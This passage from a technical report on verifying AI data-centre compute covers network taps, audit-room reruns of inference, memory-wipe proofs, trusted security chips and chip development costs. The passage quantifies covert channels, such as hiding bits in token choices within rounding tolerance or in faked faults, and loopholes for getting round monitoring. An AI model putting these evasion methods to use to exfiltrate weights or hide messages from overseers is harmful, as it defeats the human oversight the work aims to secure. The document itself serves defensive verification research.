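A single token would be even easier to guess from its hash than training settings would, because a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or covering many packets with each hash.

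The warden can't remove messages hidden in the model's answers, because rewriting the answers could spoil the service. Finding these messages requires running the model again in the audit room.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator divides long sums among many circuits, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. Rerunning a model honestly on a different set-up can therefore produce a different token.

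If auditors tolerate these differences, an operator can exploit them by choosing tokens that rounding might have produced. Cankaya and colleagues cite tests by Rinberg and others on a 30-billion-parameter model, where checks with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 left room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, compared with about 17 without checks. At a site with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, 0.1 bits per token adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the operator controls all the answers.

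Exact re-execution would close the gap. Cankaya describes Verde, a system that fixes the order of the arithmetic and uses 32-bit numbers to get bit-identical results from several Nvidia GPUs. But most services use shorter numbers because they are faster. Cankaya prefers to let the operator work normally and log the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The audit room can then imitate the original rounding, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using software he hasn't optimised for speed. DeepSeek has also released software that makes a large production model deterministic, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact re-execution of inference therefore looks achievable, but it isn't clear how slow the imitation would be for a frontier model.

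*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that can work with imperfect reruns. The system measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, and treats the unexplained information as an upper limit on what the operator could have smuggled out.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the audit room. In one test, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

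### Training runs

Training is harder to monitor because most of its traffic stays inside the data centre. One H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with nearby GPUs over NVLink, more than 20 times what the whole 100,000-GPU site above sends to its customers.

The verifier could draw the boundary around the entire training cluster and tap only the links to the outside. These taps would record incoming data and commands, and would make it hard to move a secretly trained model out. They would record much less about the training itself, and might miss a secret experiment whose result fits in a few bits, such as which of two training methods works better.

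Taps on the internal links could record gradients (the corrections that accelerators exchange during training) and saved checkpoints. This traffic is far too large to record in full, so the taps would have to sample it randomly. A tap between racks would also miss traffic that stays within a rack.

Tapping the internal links also raises hardware problems. A splitter takes some of the light from the signal, and the fastest links may not have enough to spare. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has compared tap technologies for signal strength, reliability and delay. It is still investigating whether passive splitters work on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols a second.

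Many connections within racks are copper, which a passive splitter can't copy, so a tap would have to receive the electrical signal, decode it and send it on. Cankaya reports in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that current signal repeaters each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and expects copper taps to be at least a year away from being manufactured. They would also need chip vendors' help, which weakens the case for using off-the-shelf parts.

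Even a good sample of internal traffic would need interpreting. The open problems Baker and colleagues list include how to use the data passing between accelerators to show that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

### Wiping the memory

Taps can't detect a forbidden model that was already in the servers' memory when monitoring began. The verifier can require the operator to wipe the memory, so that everything the servers use afterwards has to come in through a tap.

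To prove that the memory has been wiped, the operator fills it with numbers calculated from a value the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time to reply. An operator who kept a secret model would have to discard some of the numbers to make room, and couldn't recalculate them in time.

Amodo Design tested this method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, and on hardware with H200 GPUs, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The Raspberry Pi program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of RAM and all of an attached disk. On the larger machine, the team assumed a time limit of 1 millisecond. The processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so they arranged the numbers so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

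Most of the hashes are intermediate steps that the program later overwrites. Filling 130 GiB as a single block would take about 2,000 hashes for every number it keeps, and more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into small blocks makes this much faster. Scaling up from the tests, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for all the RAM and GPU memory in a tray of GB200s, Nvidia's combined CPU and GPU units. This estimate replaces earlier results that had left out part of the security requirement.

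Disks are the main obstacle. Filling a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second took around 1 hour 35 minutes, an average of only about 160 MiB a second. At that rate, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help.

The wiping program and drivers need a small amount of memory, which samdorey expects to get below 1 GiB. That is still enough to hold a model with about 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but far too little for a frontier model.

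The time limit also leaves a loophole. Fetching data from another server's memory takes only 1 or 2 microseconds, so a server could answer in time with numbers stored on a nearby server. The verifier would need to disconnect the server from nearby ones or wipe them all at the same time. Cankaya suggests that much more precise timing could reveal where the data is, but knows of no demonstration that this can distinguish one server's main memory from another's.

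### When a mismatch is only a fault

If token 212 of a 500-token answer comes out differently in the audit room's rerun, the operator may have hidden a message in that token or given false settings, or the difference may have an innocent cause.

A sensible first step would be to repeat the calculation with the recorded tokens as input. If only token 212 is wrong, a brief memory error is a plausible cause. Mismatches that keep appearing in one customer's answers would be much harder to explain by chance. If the three sets of computers in the room produce different results from one another, the fault may well be in the room.

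With so many checks, some false alarms are unavoidable. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed (an invented rate) and the room performed 10,000 reruns a day, the verifier would get about one false alarm a day. The verifier would notice ten in a day, but probably not one extra each week.

Cankaya is stricter about missing data. An operator who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails the challenge. In the Oxford paper's worst case, a year of plaintext would fill 45,000 hard drives. If 1 per cent of them failed each year (another invented figure), the operator would lose 450 drives, so even an honest operator would need spare copies to avoid failing a challenge.

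A dishonest operator can also fake faults to send information out. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 a day. The operator could send up to 13 bits per failure, or about 1,250 bits a day, by choosing where to cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. That is too little to move a model but enough to report the result of a secret experiment. Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for unusual failure rates and, if necessary, having the warden add fake failures to obscure the message.

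The verifier could abuse faults as well. If its computer in the audit room deliberately gave a wrong result, the room would withhold the verdict, and the verifier could learn one bit about the operator's data from the missing verdict. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

### What it might cost

Cankaya's target is a total cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. His estimates for the taps are within that range:

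| Links monitored | Upfront cost, share of data centre | For a $1 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Under 0.01 per cent | Under $100,000 |
| Between accelerators and to storage | About 0.2 to 1.5 per cent | $2 million to $15 million |

The estimate for outside links assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic expected from customers' requests. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question.

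Storage could cost more than the outside taps. The Oxford paper puts the cost of the 45,000 drives at about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a 100,000-GPU data centre. That estimate covers only one copy of the data and excludes the servers needed to run the drives, but compression and larger messages could reduce the volume of data by several orders of magnitude.

Neither estimate includes the audit rooms, the guards or the time lost to memory wipes. A monthly 43-minute wipe would take up about 0.1 per cent of the servers' time, and a monthly 24-hour wipe that included the disks would take up more than 3 per cent. The target of 1 per cent therefore looks realistic for inference with taps on the outside links, but much less so for a training cluster with internal taps and regular full wipes. The tap and storage estimates all come from Cankaya and his co-authors, and nobody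 has yet checked them against a working installation.

### What people still have to guard

The taps are useful only if the operator has no other way to communicate with the servers. Cankaya's design therefore requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors also examine random samples of the splitters, one-way links, sensors and seals. They may need to remove a splitter without notice and take it apart in a laboratory, so the operator must keep spares ready.

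Servers can also leak data through radio signals, sound and power lines. Blocking these channels completely is probably unrealistic, so Cankaya aims to keep the leakage below a few kilobits a second. At 1 kilobit a second, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. He proposes radio jammers and power-line filters, but the best filters today are made in small batches, mostly by hand, and his jamming method still needs to be demonstrated in hardware.

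The audit room needs stricter protection because it contains computers the verifier controls and data the operator must keep secret. Leaking even a few bits could matter. The room may need only three racks, so guarding it heavily is more practical than guarding the whole data centre that way.

The design still doesn't cover undeclared data centres. A reply to a comment on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong, described the likely solutions as more political than technical.

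## Whether a custom chip can be trusted by people who did not make it

Two rival states can both inspect the simple optical splitters in Cankaya's design. A guarantee processor is much harder to examine, and a verifier who accepts its signatures has to trust the people who designed and made it. An organisation that wants outsiders to accept such a chip has to defend five claims:

1. It can publish the chip's design.
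2. Reviewers can find the serious flaws in the published design.
3. The factory makes the chip according to that design.
4. An outsider can confirm this for the chips in use.
5. Nobody has a copy of the chips' private keys.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Even if the public design is flawless, outsiders can't trust the chip if the factory made something else, or if the chip matches the design but somebody copied its key.

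### What designers can publish

Engineers write a chip's logic as code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the layered pattern the factory prints onto silicon. Designers can usually publish the code and the netlist. But Flashbots explains that producing the layout requires a kit of standard building blocks from the factory, and the factory's secrecy agreements normally cover both the kit and the layout.

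Some factories have opened their kits for old processes. The most advanced one Flashbots listed was for 130 nanometres, compared with about 2 for the newest chips (smaller numbers mean finer features). On bunniestudios, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argues that old processes suit security chips poorly because they offer too little memory and are too slow for the latest cryptography. A reader replied that a larger chip would have room for the memory. Huang answered that such a chip might cost $200 instead of $5, and that almost everybody would buy the cheaper one. He may well be right about phones and bank cards, but $200 is small next to the price of an AI accelerator, which costs tens of thousands of dollars.

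Huang's Baochip-1x, described in bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) and related posts, is a 22-nanometre compromise between open and closed design. He has published the code for every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal data bus, the USB connection and the voltage regulators. He compares these parts to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged, but admits that he can't rule out a backdoor in them. He thinks it could be more than a decade before fully open tools and factories can produce competitive chips.

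Certification also discourages openness. Common Criteria, the international standard that evaluators use for most security chips, treats a flaw as less serious if it is harder to find. A chip with a public design can therefore score worse than a closed chip with the same flaws.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust. Google started the project in 2018, and the non-profit lowRISC has maintained it since 2019. OpenNET's *В Chromebook началась интеграция открытых чипов OpenTitan* lists its main parts as a small open processor called Ibex, circuits for encryption and signatures, a random number generator, a key manager and protected memory. OpenTitan comes as a separate chip called Earl Grey and as a block called Darjeeling that other companies can build into larger chips.

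Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing Earl Grey were on sale, and that it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). The first models were two versions of a Dell Chromebook 11, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?*. OpenTitan (2026) announced in August that commercial server chips had adopted Darjeeling, but did not name them. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes Earl Grey, so a verifier has to consider who could influence Nuvoton as well as who wrote the code.

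Reviewers have examined OpenTitan more thoroughly than most security chips. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night and exercise over 90 per cent of the design's code and functions. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks on finished chips using lasers, electromagnetic pulses and measurements of the signals the chips leak. The German laboratory worked with Google and lowRISC and concluded that the security model was robust, but its account doesn't list individual flaws. Other laboratories can repeat the attacks because the test software is public. These attacks test how well the chip resists tampering, but they can't confirm that the factory followed the design.

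Some of the supporting documents are not public. OpenTitan (2026) announced in January that only paying members would have access to the full test reports, and only members at the highest tier to the checklists for sending the design to a factory. The design is also large, at 445,000 lines of code.

Caliptra is an open root of trust designed to be built into data-centre chips. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* explains that it began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and moved to the CHIPS Alliance. Caliptra gives a chip an identity, measures its firmware at start-up and signs attestation reports, in the same way for CPUs, GPUs, AI accelerators and network chips. It reuses parts of OpenTitan. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells a key-storage block for Caliptra, names ASPEED, a maker of server management chips, as a company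 with Caliptra products.

In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) reported that its analysis software had found 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's 300,000 lines of code. It detailed one type of flaw, in how a controller stores its current state. If the controller stores "locked" as 00 and "unlocked" as 01, an attacker who flips a single bit with a voltage pulse can unlock it. Using codes that differ in many bits makes this much harder. Caspia sells the software that produced these findings, so Caliptra's developers need to confirm the numbers. But Caspia could analyse Caliptra without anyone's permission, which is an advantage of publishing the design.

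Formal verification can go further than testing because it proves mathematically that a design satisfies a stated rule for every possible input. For example, a proof could show that a private key never reaches an output pin. Verification becomes much harder as designs grow, and Cankaya thinks only very minimal designs can meet this standard. A proof also covers only the stated rules, and it applies to the design rather than the finished chip.

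### How a finished chip can differ from its design

Someone could alter the layout before the factory receives it, the factory could change what it prints, or a supplier could swap the finished chips. An altered chip could contain a small extra memory that responds only after a secret sequence of commands, and a test that reads every known address would not find it.

Other changes don't add any circuits. Transistors work because the silicon contains small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can change what a circuit does while its layout looks the same in an optical image. Cankaya describes such changes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, but Flashbots says laboratories have detected them by taking chips apart layer by layer. A laboratory that finds a change it was looking for hasn't shown that it would find an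 unknown one, so a cautious verifier should not assume it would. Even if this method finds the change, it destroys the chip, which can't go back into a server.

### What imaging can confirm

| Method | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | Memories, processor cores and, in older processes, individual gates | Resolution of about a micron (1,000 nanometres); little of the wiring |
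| Electron microscope | Fine detail in every layer | Destroys the chip |
| X-ray ptychography | Transistors and wiring in three dimensions, without damage | Needs an X-ray source the size of a building |
| Scan chain, an electrical test | Whether small groups of gates give the right answers | An altered chip can recognise the test and behave correctly during it |

Huang's infrared method works because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and above. He shines infrared light through the back of a chip, and a modified digital camera records the reflections from the lowest layer of metal. The chip can stay on its circuit board. His automated machine scans a whole chip in minutes, and he expects simpler equipment could cost hundreds to perhaps thousands of dollars. X-ray ptychography gives much more detail, but Huang says it takes about three hours to image 20 cubic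 microns, a cube less than 3 microns on a side.

On a 130-nanometre chip, the infrared method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, but an inspector can still rule out the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits. Huang estimates that a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory in an uninspected chip, but at most a few dozen bytes in one that is imaged. He isn't certain that the method would reveal one extra row of memory added by an insider at the factory.

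Huang would combine the infrared images with scan chains, which load test patterns into the chip's registers and read out the results. A chip that behaves correctly only during a test needs extra gates to detect the test and produce the right answers. If the images show no room for those gates, passing the test is much stronger evidence that the chip can be trusted. The method has to work at the scale of dozens of gates at 22 nanometres, and Huang hasn't yet proved how much logic an attacker would need to fool a given test.

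The method also requires the manufacturer to polish the back of the chip, leave it exposed and share its secret test patterns. An exposed back rules out the meshes and coatings that protect a chip from tampering. Huang designed the method for owners who distrust the vendor and want to check their own chips. In AI verification, the owner is the party under suspicion, so the verifier would have to inspect the chip, seal it and then prevent anyone from replacing it.

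Without the layout, an outsider can only compare chips with one another, and won't notice a change present in all of them. Flashbots suggests the factory could show the layout to a committee, which would then publish a reference image. At least one member would have to be honest, and the factory would choose the members.

### The record in nuclear arms control

Nuclear warhead inspections raise a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the host won't reveal the warhead's design. A device could measure the contents and display only yes or no. But the host may fear that the device secretly records the design, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to display yes.

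According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

This history is a bad sign for a guarantee processor, which would have to install updates, check signatures and recalculate parts of an AI workload. The larger number of chips might help. An AI agreement would need thousands of identical chips, so destroying a few hundred to examine them would be more practical than it is for a small number of specialised detectors.

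### Sampling, FPGAs and several suppliers

Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. If the factory made the same change to every chip, taking one apart could be enough to find it, provided the laboratory has the layout and recognises the change. A sample of 300 would probably reveal a change made to 1 per cent of the chips. But if only one chip in a batch of 10,000 has been altered, destroying 300 gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

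Flashbots proposes assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer who alters a single chip can't send it to a particular data centre. It also proposes assigning inspectors at random and having a second inspector check any reported problem. The precise electron microscopes used for inspection cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If inspection destroys the chip, a second inspector can't examine it, so a dishonest inspector could try to frame the manufacturer with pictures of a different chip.

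FPGAs also reduce the need to trust the factory, because the user loads the logic after manufacture from a configuration that anyone can inspect. Their regular grid of circuits may be easier to check for physical changes. The user can choose at random among many configurations that do the same job, so the factory can't know which circuits will handle the private key. Huang built an earlier device, Precursor, around an FPGA because he couldn't inspect dedicated security chips, but the FPGA made it expensive. The grid and the circuits that load the configuration are still closed designs. Cankaya mentions FPGAs with specially protected supply chains in air-defence networks, which shows that one government can come to trust such a chip, but not that its rival would.

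Petrie and Aarne also consider buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, giving all three the same work and accepting any result that two agree on. Suppose, for illustration, that each manufacturer has an independent 10 per cent chance of having made a compromised chip. The chance that at least two are compromised is then 2.8 per cent. Voting protects the result but not secrets, because one compromised chip is enough to leak them, and the chance of having at least one rises from 10 per cent with one manufacturer to about 27 per cent with three. Petrie and Aarne add that one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

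The extra chips add cost, and something still has to compare their answers and count the votes. Different suppliers may also share a factory or a piece of design software, in which case their chips could all have the same flaw. Cankaya describes SAFER PATH, a research system in which a small trusted component controls many untrusted processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA, so it demonstrated the arrangement but not the benefit of different suppliers.

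### Keys that leave no trace

A microscope can reveal an altered circuit but not a copied key, because copying a key does not change the chip. A factory that injects keys into chips could keep copies, so a trustworthy chip has to generate its own keys, preferably after the last untrusted party has handled it.

Flashbots favours combining two sources of keys, so that an attacker would need both keys. The first source is a random number generator on the chip, which could create a key when the operator receives the chip. The key's storage would connect only to the generator, so that nobody could write in a key of their own choice. The second source is a physically unclonable function, which would supply the other key.

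Verifiers can test a sample of a random number generator's output for obvious patterns, but a sabotaged generator could produce numbers that look random even though they come from a small set. If a generator that should choose among 2¹²⁸ keys secretly chose among 2³², a computer making a million guesses a second could try them all in about 72 minutes. According to Flashbots, changes to dopants that weaken an unclonable function may be the hardest kind of change to detect with infrared imaging. PUFsecurity's key block passed an independent assessment in 2026, which focused on attacks against the finished product, such as disturbing its voltage. A verifier would also need evidence about who handled the chip while it was creating its keys.

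OpenTitan lets a new owner control which software the chip accepts, which helps a company that doesn't want to depend on the vendor for updates. In a monitored data centre, the operator shouldn't have that power alone, because it could then load software that signs false statements. Petrie and Aarne's rule that several parties must sign every update would prevent this.

### Which verifier should accept which chip

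Petrie and Aarne think that a small, open processor can earn trust through public review and random inspection. Huang's argument about deterrence supports them. Planting a hidden circuit may cost an attacker tens of millions of dollars, an investment that looks much less attractive if many people routinely inspect chips.

Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to chips that two rival states both trust. His alternative, cross-checking, still requires each state to have its own trusted chips, and he counts a chip as trusted only if that state made and assembled it at home. He acknowledges that protecting the supply chain of even some supporting parts takes years and expensive infrastructure. A country without suitable factories would have to rely on an ally.

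For a regulator overseeing companies in its own country, Petrie and Aarne's approach seems better. The regulator can demand the layout, visit the factory and choose chips for destruction, and most AI companies would struggle to corrupt an independent chipmaker without someone revealing it. Close allies could probably use the same approach if they supervised production together. A customer who wants to know which model answered a question needs even less assurance, so an ordinary commercial root of trust may be enough.

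Between the United States and China, Cankaya's approach is the safer choice for now. Either state might be able to influence a factory, and each would worry that a shared chip could leak its secrets as well as sign false reports. Cross-checking could expose a leak even if the operator didn't know what was inside the verifier's device. A vote among three chips in a sealed enclosure doesn't give the operator the same protection. However, cross-checking only produces evidence. To have hardware that could stop a forbidden workload, the two states would have to agree on who controls it, and they would again need a chip that both trust.

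### The same tests for a closed accelerator

Commercial AI accelerators do much worse on the five claims. Their makers keep the designs secret, so outside reviewers see only what they are shown. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security logic on Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified, but outsiders can't repeat the proof without the design. Infrared images also reveal less about these chips because they are made with advanced processes, where Huang expects an attacker could have hundreds of gates to work with.

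Destructive sampling would be expensive too. The 8,000 chips in the Russian smuggling case were worth about $37,500 each. At that price, 300 accelerators would cost more than $11 million, compared with $60,000 for 300 verification chips at $200 each. Without the layout, the laboratory could find an accelerator that differed from the others, but not a change that Nvidia or its factory had made to all of them. The maker also certifies the keys, so the verifier has to trust the maker not to certify a false one.

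Adding Caliptra to an accelerator would let reviewers read the design of the part that identifies the chip and measures its firmware. The design of the arithmetic circuits would remain closed, and the factory could still have changed the Caliptra block.

Customers of the newest products must trust more than one company. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reports that AMD describes Google's TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Google designs the accelerator and AMD supplies the host processors. A business that mainly worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator might reasonably accept this, but a rival state would have to trust two American companies, their factories and everyone who could put pressure on them.

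## What it costs to develop a custom chip

"Custom silicon" can mean a chip that costs a few thousand dollars to manufacture or one that costs a billion dollars to develop. Most of the money goes on non-recurring engineering, the one-off work of designing a chip and preparing a factory to make it, which costs the same whether the factory makes ten chips or ten million.

### Three different projects

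A small security chip keeps a private key, counts upwards, hashes data and signs the results. It doesn't have to be fast, so an old manufacturing process will do. In its latest offer, *GF180MCU Run 3*, the Singapore company wafer.space charges $3,000 to $8,000 for 1,000 copies of a customer's 180-nanometre chip, made in a production run shared with other customers' designs. A team that wanted its own run would need its own masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. A reader commenting on bunniestudios in 2022 put a full set for 180 nanometres at under $90,000. Neither price includes the designers' pay. At $300,000 per person-year with overheads (an invented figure, used in all the calculations below), a team of five working for two years would add $3 million.

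A monitoring chip on an accelerator's data path has to keep up with the network. Petrie and Aarne want it to encrypt 800 gigabits a second, with a clear route to 1,600. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, so 800 gigabits a second is 6.25 billion blocks a second. If each encryption circuit finishes one block per clock cycle, the chip needs 63 circuits at 100 MHz or 7 at 1 GHz. Moving the data in and out is harder. A standard wafer.space chip has at most 56 signal connections. If half carried incoming data and half carried outgoing data, each would have to handle almost 29 gigabits a second, far more than ordinary connections on a 180-nanometre chip can. The design would need a newer process and specialised transceivers. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a whole flexHEG programme, including the chip's design, would cost $10 million to $100 million.

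A full AI accelerator costs far more to develop. Reuters reported in February 2025, citing industry sources, that one version of a chip for an ambitious AI programme could cost $500 million, and that software and surrounding equipment could double this. The report was about OpenAI, which then had about 40 people working on its first accelerator with the chip company Broadcom. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of these accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026. If each one used 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking (an invented figure), that would be 5 million accelerators, and $1 billion of development would add $200 to the cost of each. A verifier who wanted only 5,000 trustworthy accelerators would pay $200,000 per chip for the same development work.

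| Project | Likely process | One-off cost | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small security chip | 180 nm | $3,000 to $90,000 for manufacturing, plus staff | 2022 to 2026 |
| Monitoring chip for the data path | 22 nm or newer | $10 million to $100 million, including enclosure and software | April 2025 |
| Full AI accelerator | About 3 nm | $500 million to $1 billion | February 2025 |

Hobbyists and students can also make a chip described as an accelerator for a few thousand dollars. One design in wafer.space's second run, SlugTPU, multiplies 8-by-8 blocks of numbers. If it does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle at 50 MHz (a speed assumed for this estimate), an H100 is about 300,000 times as fast.

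### Where the money goes

In 2022, Huang wrote that the 22-nanometre security chip he advised on would cost upwards of $20 million to tape out, meaning to finish the design and release it to the factory. In *Baochip-1x*, a 2026 Hacker News discussion of the finished chip, he said that the masks cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that design tools and staff typically bring the total to tens of millions.

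The table divides a $20 million budget in this way. It assumes $5 million for masks and 25 person-years of work, the midpoint of the 10 to 40 that Petrie and Aarne estimate for designing a guarantee processor.

| Component | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Writing the design, simulating it and arranging the layout | $7.5 million |
| Masks | One plate for each step of printing the chip | $5 million |
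| Licensed circuit blocks | Ready-made parts, such as a processor, a USB connection or memory | |
| Design software | Commercial programs for layout and checking | |
| Packaging | Mounting the bare silicon so that a circuit board can use it | |
| Testing | Equipment and programs that reject faulty chips | |
| Certification | An outside laboratory's evaluation | |
| Total for the last five | | $7.5 million |

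The breakdown of the last $7.5 million depends heavily on the project. Open designs can save licence fees, but paying for a proven design can reduce the risk of failure. The company behind the 22-nanometre chip paid for an ARM processor core because it had already worked in millions of products. The open core Huang preferred came without a warranty, and a fatal bug in it could have wasted the $20 million.

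Packaging can be cheap. For example, wafer.space charges $1,500 to mount 1,000 chips on small circuit boards. Testing costs more at higher volumes because someone has to develop an automatic test. Huang screened the first few hundred of his chips by hand, which would be impractical for 100,000.

Certification is optional for a prototype, but bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* explains that large customers won't buy a security chip without it. A verifier may not care about a commercial certificate, but it would still want skilled outsiders to attack the chip and would presumably have to pay them.

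The $20 million doesn't cover a second attempt. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14 per cent of projects produced a working chip on the first try. Some faults can be fixed by changing only a few masks, but a serious one could require a new set, which costs $5 million. If ten engineers spent nine months on the correction, their pay would add $2.25 million. The total of $7.25 million is more than a third of the original budget, so a team would probably need to raise more than $20 million.

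### How the process changes the price

The jump in mask prices is the main reason to stay with an old process. A set that costs $5 million at 22 nanometres is more than 55 times as expensive as the $90,000 set at 180. Prices on shared runs, where many customers split the cost of the masks, rise less steeply. Europractice, a European service that sells places on these runs, publishes prices for several processes at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. These are its standard rates for 2026:

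| Process | Price per square millimetre | Smallest possible order |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | €913 | €5,478 |
| 130 nm | €1,760 | €21,120 |
| 55 nm | €5,170 | €46,530 |
| 28 nm | €12,430 | €49,720 |
| 22 nm | €17,820 | €71,280 |
| 12 nm | €27,500 | €110,000 |

A square millimetre of chip area costs almost 20 times as much at 22 nanometres as at 180 nanometres, but it holds many more transistors. If process names reflected real dimensions, which they do only loosely, it would hold about 67 times as many, and each transistor would cost less than a third as much. Huang calls 22 and 28 nanometres the "sweet spot" for cost per transistor, provided that the customer can afford the masks.

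A shared run also lets a team find its mistakes before paying for those masks. At Europractice's rate, a chip 4 mm on a side, about the size of the 22-nanometre chip Huang shows, would cost about €285,000. That's a lot for a prototype but far less than a failed mask set. Places can be hard to get, though. Europractice warns that several runs at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, are "extremely loaded", and its 2026 calendar has only two deadlines for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Missing one could delay a team by several months.

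### How Huang's open processor shared a chip

Huang got a 22-nanometre chip with a processor he chose, without venture capital or a fortune of his own, by a method he calls hitchhiking. Crossbar, a memory company, was the chip's main designer and, according to his statement on hackers.pub, also paid for the tape-out. Crossbar wanted his advice on making a security chip more open. He agreed on condition that he could add a processor core of his choice and sell a version of the chip under his own brand.

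Including Huang's processor required little of Crossbar in engineering terms. Memory and connections to the outside take up most of a modern chip, while the processor in Huang's version, the Baochip-1x, occupies a couple of per cent of the area. The layout had unused space, and the open core carried no royalties. Huang also promised to build the processor so that Crossbar could switch it off if it didn't work, with little effect on the chip's power use or size. The same chip, made from one set of masks, can therefore become either of two products, depending on which processor is active.

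By 2026 Huang had handed out hundreds of samples and was waiting for two production wafers, which he expected to yield a few thousand chips for sale. If he had paid $20 million in development costs himself and sold 4,000 chips, he would have needed $5,000 from each just to recover that money.

The drawback of this arrangement is that Huang could advise Crossbar but not decide for it, and he had no say in a few blocks that stayed closed. One of these is the real-time clock. He says normal operation doesn't require it, but a chip that signs logs needs accurate time, which Petrie and Aarne list among their design goals. A verifier would also want proof that the switched-off ARM core stays off. One of Huang's readers raised this concern and wasn't sure how anyone could check it electrically.

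Still, a verification project could try something similar. A company that already plans a server management chip or a network controller might have room on it for a guarantee processor, and would bear most of the risk anyway. The company would also have to want the processor on its chip, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

### Shared production runs

At the cheap end, several services sell small areas of silicon on old processes for a fixed price:

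| Service | Price | Chip area | Chips supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, 180 nm | $3,000, $5,000 or $8,000 | 4.9, about 9.9 or 20.1 mm² | 1,000 |
| Cadence, 130 nm | $10,000 | Up to 18.6 mm² | 40 |
| IHP, 130 nm, open designs | €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² | As ordered | 20 |

The wafer.space prices are for its third run, and early buyers pay $1,000 less. Cadence, which makes design software, buys space at the American factory SkyWater. SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* gives the terms. IHP, a German research institute with its own production line, says its price per square millimetre falls if customers' combined orders cover enough area, and that its simpler process takes about six months.

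Cadence's price works out at $250 a chip, and the largest wafer.space design at $8. The number of chips matters because forty are enough to show that a design works but leave few to take apart under a microscope. A verifier who followed the earlier sampling example would want to destroy 300.

In wafer.space's smallest chip size, the standard ring of connections leaves only 1.73 of the 4.9 square millimetres for circuits. The largest size leaves 12.92 square millimetres, which was enough in the first run for a simple processor that can run Linux.

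Tiny Tapeout divides the area further by putting many people's designs on one chip, each in its own tile. Everybody receives a copy of the whole chip. In *Wafer.space*, Tiny Tapeout announced a target of about 1,000 standard cells (small building blocks such as logic gates) per tile for the 180-nanometre version. This is plenty for learning, and perhaps for testing a counter or part of a hash circuit. A verifier would be unlikely to accept a finished security chip that also contained dozens of strangers' designs.

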